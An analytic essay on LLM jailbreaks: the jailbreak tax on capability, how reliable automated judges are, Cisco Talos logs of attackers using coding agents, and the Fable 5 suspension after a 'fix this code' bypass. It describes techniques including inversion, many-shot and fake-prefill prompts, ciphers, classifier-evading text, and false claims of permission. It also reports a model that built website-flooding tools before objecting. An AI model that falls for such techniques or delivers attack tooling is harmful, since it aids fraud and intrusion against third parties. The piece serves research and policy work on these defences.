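Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend on newer models. These Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

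On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason as much as possible, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the jailbroken figures averaged over all 28 methods:

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
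| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus's loss comes from the cloning test. Its average loss on the other four tests is about 3.5%. The cloning percentages are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so the drop would be about eight questions.

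Multiple-choice tests understate how much a jailbreak degrades a model, because a model that can't work out an answer can still guess. The biosecurity questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. If we count only accuracy above 25%, Haiku's loss on this test rises from 33% to 47%, and Opus's from 2% to 3%. So the gap between the weak model and the strong one is probably wider than the averages suggest.

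The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters more to an attacker than how much the jailbreak reduced that quality. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Both studies' findings may be correct for the jailbreaks they tested. Nineteen of the 28 methods that Zhu and colleagues tested put the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. The methods that reduced performance most in the earlier study used no cipher, so a larger model had less chance to benefit from that skill. The 2026 results are the better guide to today's models, though they cover only one company's models and rest on the assumption that performance losses on harmless questions also occur on harmful ones.

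### What this means for the two families

Zhu and colleagues' collection includes an inversion prompt, which asks for a normal reply and then a "semantically opposite" one. It also includes three techniques related to response conditioning: a many-shot pattern, a prefill containing a forged safety verdict, and a prompt with fake role tags.

None of these jailbreaks relies on a cipher. For the non-cipher methods that the researchers call typical, the loss in performance fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% on the stronger models. The inversion prompt probably reduces recent Claude models' performance only slightly too, but a result for a group of methods is weak evidence about any one of them. Another non-cipher method still reduced performance by 10% to 14% on two of the stronger models.

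Contrast questions could reduce the usefulness of a model's answers more than this inversion prompt does. The Claude tests spelled out every question, whereas a contrast question can leave the model to infer what the user wants. If it infers wrongly, the answer may be accurate but about something else.

The evidence on many-shot prompts is mixed. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more text generally reduced accuracy more, which suggests that adding hundreds of examples would make a model's answers less accurate. But Nikolić and colleagues found that many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only slightly. Many-shot prompts leave the final question unchanged, and the examples may even show the model what a good answer looks like.

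The results were different when Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required searching and delegating work to other agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, and the many-shot pattern reduced it by 75.6%, to about 14%. This may be because a prompt full of short classification exercises prepares the model poorly for a long research task. The researchers call this test preliminary. An attacker who adapted the prompt to the task would probably lose less performance.

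Attackers can also avoid a large loss of accuracy. The strongest method in the collection, boundary point jailbreaking, automatically searches for text that stops a classifier from blocking the request that follows. It got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's classifiers on three models and reduced accuracy on the science tests by less than 5%. Getting past a classifier doesn't guarantee a useful answer, but the result gives developers less reason to expect that classifiers will force attackers to disguise requests in ways that ruin the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe.

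### How far can one trust the judge?

Harmful requests have no answer key, so research on inversion and response conditioning relies on judges. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four automated judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled, about 45% of them as harmful. Gao's figures imply that a classifier built for the task would have reported a success rate of 53%, while three small general-purpose models would have reported 36%, 8% and 3%.

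Gao then took answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added a one-sentence refusal at the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The general-purpose models reversed 39% to 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. When Gao presented the same text as educational, the general-purpose models reversed 31% to 81% of their verdicts.

An answer to a contrast question includes this kind of framing by design, because the harmful half comes with sincere advice on protection. Gao's judges also read only the first 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the harmful half of a long contrast answer might start after that. A weak judge could therefore make the measured success rate much too low.

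GPT-4 sometimes labels safe answers harmful, so Sachdeva and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if one of the authors also labeled it harmful. Their labels matched GPT-4's about 90% of the time. The labels covered only whether an answer broke the providers' usage policies, and nobody checked whether the frauds it described would work.

Wrongly flagged answers become a serious problem when an attack makes many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Some of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

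That 22% shouldn't be used to correct other studies. Contrast questions got at most two tries each, which leaves little room for this error. FAR.AI's prefill results are more exposed to it because they count the best of 115 openings, although two judges had to agree. Schwinn and colleagues also report that four other judges did little better than chance, but they tested those judges only on answers that had already convinced one judge, which left out the easy refusals.

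The choice of judge can even change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, two newer judges differed by about 30% on each of two models.

A comparison within one study is usually more reliable than the success rates it reports. Miao and colleagues, for example, used the same judge with and without the inserted earlier reply. A judge that is too strict or too lenient would distort both success rates, so the finding that the reply helped the attack is more reliable than either rate.

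### What attackers were typing

Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* (August 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of real misuse. Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered prompt logs from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Mostly, people told the model they had permission, and it went ahead. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

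Some attackers claimed to own the systems they were attacking, and others said they were taking part in a security contest or a bug bounty. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Google's threat intelligence team also saw attackers pose as students in such a contest. Talos also saw people split a task into harmless-looking pieces, or save a claim of authorisation in the files a tool reads at the start of each session. When one model refused to help attack apps on Telegram, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

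None of this is inversion. The saved authorisations are closer to response conditioning because they shape every later reply, but they are instructions, not examples of earlier answers. One case even goes against what we would expect from response conditioning. An apparently ordinary programmer, judging by his questions, got a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic. Although its own earlier help was in the conversation, the model objected more and more as the purpose became clear, but by then it had already delivered the basic tools.

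The logs also give some evidence of whether the help made a difference. That user seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs but understood little of the code, so he probably couldn't have written it himself. Other users had poorer results. One had a model build a bulk-email system, but spent much of the time having the model fix faults it had introduced. Another had a model try around 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. Cisco Talos concluded that users' existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. But the logs have no comparison group, so they can't show how far the same people would have got without AI.

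### What such logs can miss

Talos had these logs because the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). More careful attackers, who may also prompt more carefully, are probably missing from the logs.

The logs come from coding tools, so they mainly show computer crime. Asking a contrast question about a scam on a chat website doesn't leave such a log. Talos also recovered no conversation for one credential thief and couldn't recover text files that the traffic-flooding user had given the model. It doesn't report how many people or sessions it studied, or how often each approach worked, so we can't turn "most" into a rate. Some users may have had the permission they claimed.

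Still, the absence of elaborate jailbreaks shows how little attackers needed in these cases. If a one-line claim of permission works, an attacker has no reason to prepare hundreds of examples. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether the more elaborate methods would have worked. If providers start checking claims of permission, some attackers may turn to those methods, while others will switch to an uncensored model, as one already has.

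### How seriously to take a high success rate

If the judge is sound and plain requests mostly fail, a high success rate is a serious warning to a developer that refusal training doesn't work on that kind of prompt. The developer shouldn't discount it by assuming that jailbroken answers are poor, because on the strongest models tested, most of them weren't.

A jailbreak's success rate is hard to interpret as an estimate of harm without knowing what the requests were. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so a jailbreak with a perfect score on their test would save an attacker less than an hour per question. A 5% success rate on requests for something few people know how to do could be far more dangerous than a 90% success rate on their questions.

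How much a jailbreak helps also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who asks for code can run it, discard what fails and ask again, so a modest loss of accuracy only slows them down. But a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure may have no safe or cheap way to find a mistake in it.

Contrast questions worked best on fraud, where consumer warnings already explain many of the methods. The answer may save a scammer some reading, but it only describes the methods. The people in Talos's logs had AI do work for them, in one case more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. No published test shows that a contrast question can keep a model working on a fraud for that long.

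## When is a protective request a jailbreak at all?

Advice on avoiding a scam overlaps with instructions for running one, which is probably part of why contrast questions work so well on fraud. But a contrast question includes a request for the harmful half, and many protective requests don't. Someone on a bank's fraud team and someone planning a fraud can ask in the same words how criminals persuade pensioners to move their savings, and the same answer helps them both.

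A filter that reads only the request has to treat these two people alike, however well its developers train it, because the text doesn't contain the fact that separates them. Suppose a share *q* of the people who send a particular request mean harm. Let H be the harm that follows from answering one of them, and B the benefit of answering one honest person. Blocking the request is then the better choice only if

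*q* × H > (1 − *q*) × B

If one sender in 1,000 is a fraudster, blocking makes sense only when answering the fraudster does more than 999 times as much harm as answering an honest person does good. That is unlikely for a scam that consumer websites already describe, and quite possible for a weapon. A better filter can estimate *q*, the share of senders who mean harm, more accurately for each wording, but it can't distinguish between people who use the same wording. If a provider blocks the suspicious wordings, people who mean harm will learn to ask the way honest people do, which raises *q* for the wordings that are still allowed.

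Sometimes the protective answer is enough to reveal the secret. Suppose a visitor pastes a page of fan theories about the harbour thriller into the cinema's chat and asks the assistant to remove anything that would spoil the film. The assistant deletes only the line that names the harbour master. Someone who wanted to avoid the ending would be grateful, but anyone who compares the two versions can tell that the harbour master is the smuggler.

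Software security has the same problem. To repair a program, a model has to find the flaw, and the repair shows where it was. Attackers can sometimes use a published repair to work out how to exploit the flaw on computers that haven't installed the repair yet. In June 2026, a dispute over a request to fix code led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models for 18 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

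Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

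Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around them. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked for that instead. They then turned the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

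Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two accounts may describe the same thing. A test of a repair has to attempt the attack that the repair should prevent, so the same script may well exploit the flaw in the original program.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

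Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were about the jailbreak and the deadline came afterwards.

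At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

### What did the government object to?

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials' comments to reporters and on social media. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the directive, according to Gizmodo. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether letting a foreigner send prompts to a model counts as an export.

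Officials publicly objected to the bypass, the model behind it and Anthropic's reaction. They said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. This helps explain why the government acted against Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that April.

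The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a further, much weaker claim, reported by the news site Semafor, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

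### Was the bypass dangerous?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By the company's account, it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

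Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in these results, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could check the results themselves.

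The tests are good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced. Known and planted flaws are a sensible choice for testing a safeguard, but they can't show whether the same request, made about other code, would have found flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Fable 5 had that ability underneath its safeguards. Anthropic is right that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level skill, but the exercise wasn't hard enough to expose one. The possibility that a harder test would have done so is a better reason for concern than anything Amazon's researchers extracted.

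Moussouris argued that there had been no real bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. She concluded that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic had given her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a letter, nearly 80 security experts and executives also called for an end to the restrictions. Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

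### How access returned, and at what cost

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release protocols, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not define what would justify doing so.

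Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, shrank by roughly half. Fable 5's results on other professional tasks hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier caused the drop.

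Moussouris was therefore right about the downside, but her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong for this technique. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for a repair.

### Is this inversion?

None of these sources calls the Fable 5 case inversion. It resembles inversion in structure, because the model refused to list the flaws, then did a protective task from which a person could recover them. But Amazon's researchers asked only for the repair, so the response contained no harmful half for an output classifier to catch. Correcting a program is usually ordinary work, so the result looks ordinary to a classifier.

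Whether Amazon's finding was a jailbreak depends on which of Anthropic's aims one considers. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin" and says Amazon's finding falls within it. The researchers got something that Fable 5's safeguards were set to refuse, which makes it a jailbreak in the usual sense, but they apparently got nothing that the safeguards existed to protect.

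### Four ways to draw the line

After the models returned, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
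| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

One repair job can fall into several of these categories. Fixing a known flaw is benign, finding one may be low-risk dual use, and demonstrating the exploit comes close to a high-risk activity.

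A provider can't rely on a user's stated intent, because people can lie about it. Many of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs claimed to have permission. Anthropic instead decides which activities to prohibit by comparing how much they help attackers and defenders. Its prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because Anthropic thinks attackers gain far more from them. In the inequality above, H is so large compared with B that even a small share of malicious users justifies a block.

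A provider that judges answers by how specific they are can give part of an answer. Anthropic treats high-level descriptions of cyber activity, historical flaws and textbook security practices as benign. It also accepts that the new classifier will occasionally let through material that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This approach works when defending against an attack takes less detail than carrying it out. A pensioner can learn that a real bank never asks customers to move money to a "safe account" without seeing a script for the call. But a programmer can't repair a flaw with a high-level answer, because the repair has to be exact.

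The test of added capability compares the answer with what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something valuable, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to a finding with no capability gain, however easy the technique is to use. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding would seem to get that rating.

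This test is harder to apply in advance than afterwards, because a classifier has to allow or block a search before anyone knows which flaws the search will find. The comparison also becomes more permissive as other companies release stronger models, even if those models are poorly protected. And a company that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low ratings. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that government bodies reproduce each reported attack, try it on models from several companies and respond in proportion to the risk.

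Of the four tests, only asking who is making the request adds information that identical prompts lack. If vetting reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a provider can reasonably give vetted users answers that it withholds from everyone else. Anthropic does this by offering Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

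The June directive sorted people too, but by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone means harm. Even a carefully chosen list can cause disputes. Herrera and Nolan describe how Anthropic had the government approve 111 organisations for Mythos and later added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, named in some news accounts as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

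Vetting also excludes people with good reasons to ask. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most of the organisations with the greatest need for AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. The problem is worse for fraud, where a list of trusted defenders would be of little use because anyone with a telephone may need to know how a scam works. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also don't cover scams that involve no malware.
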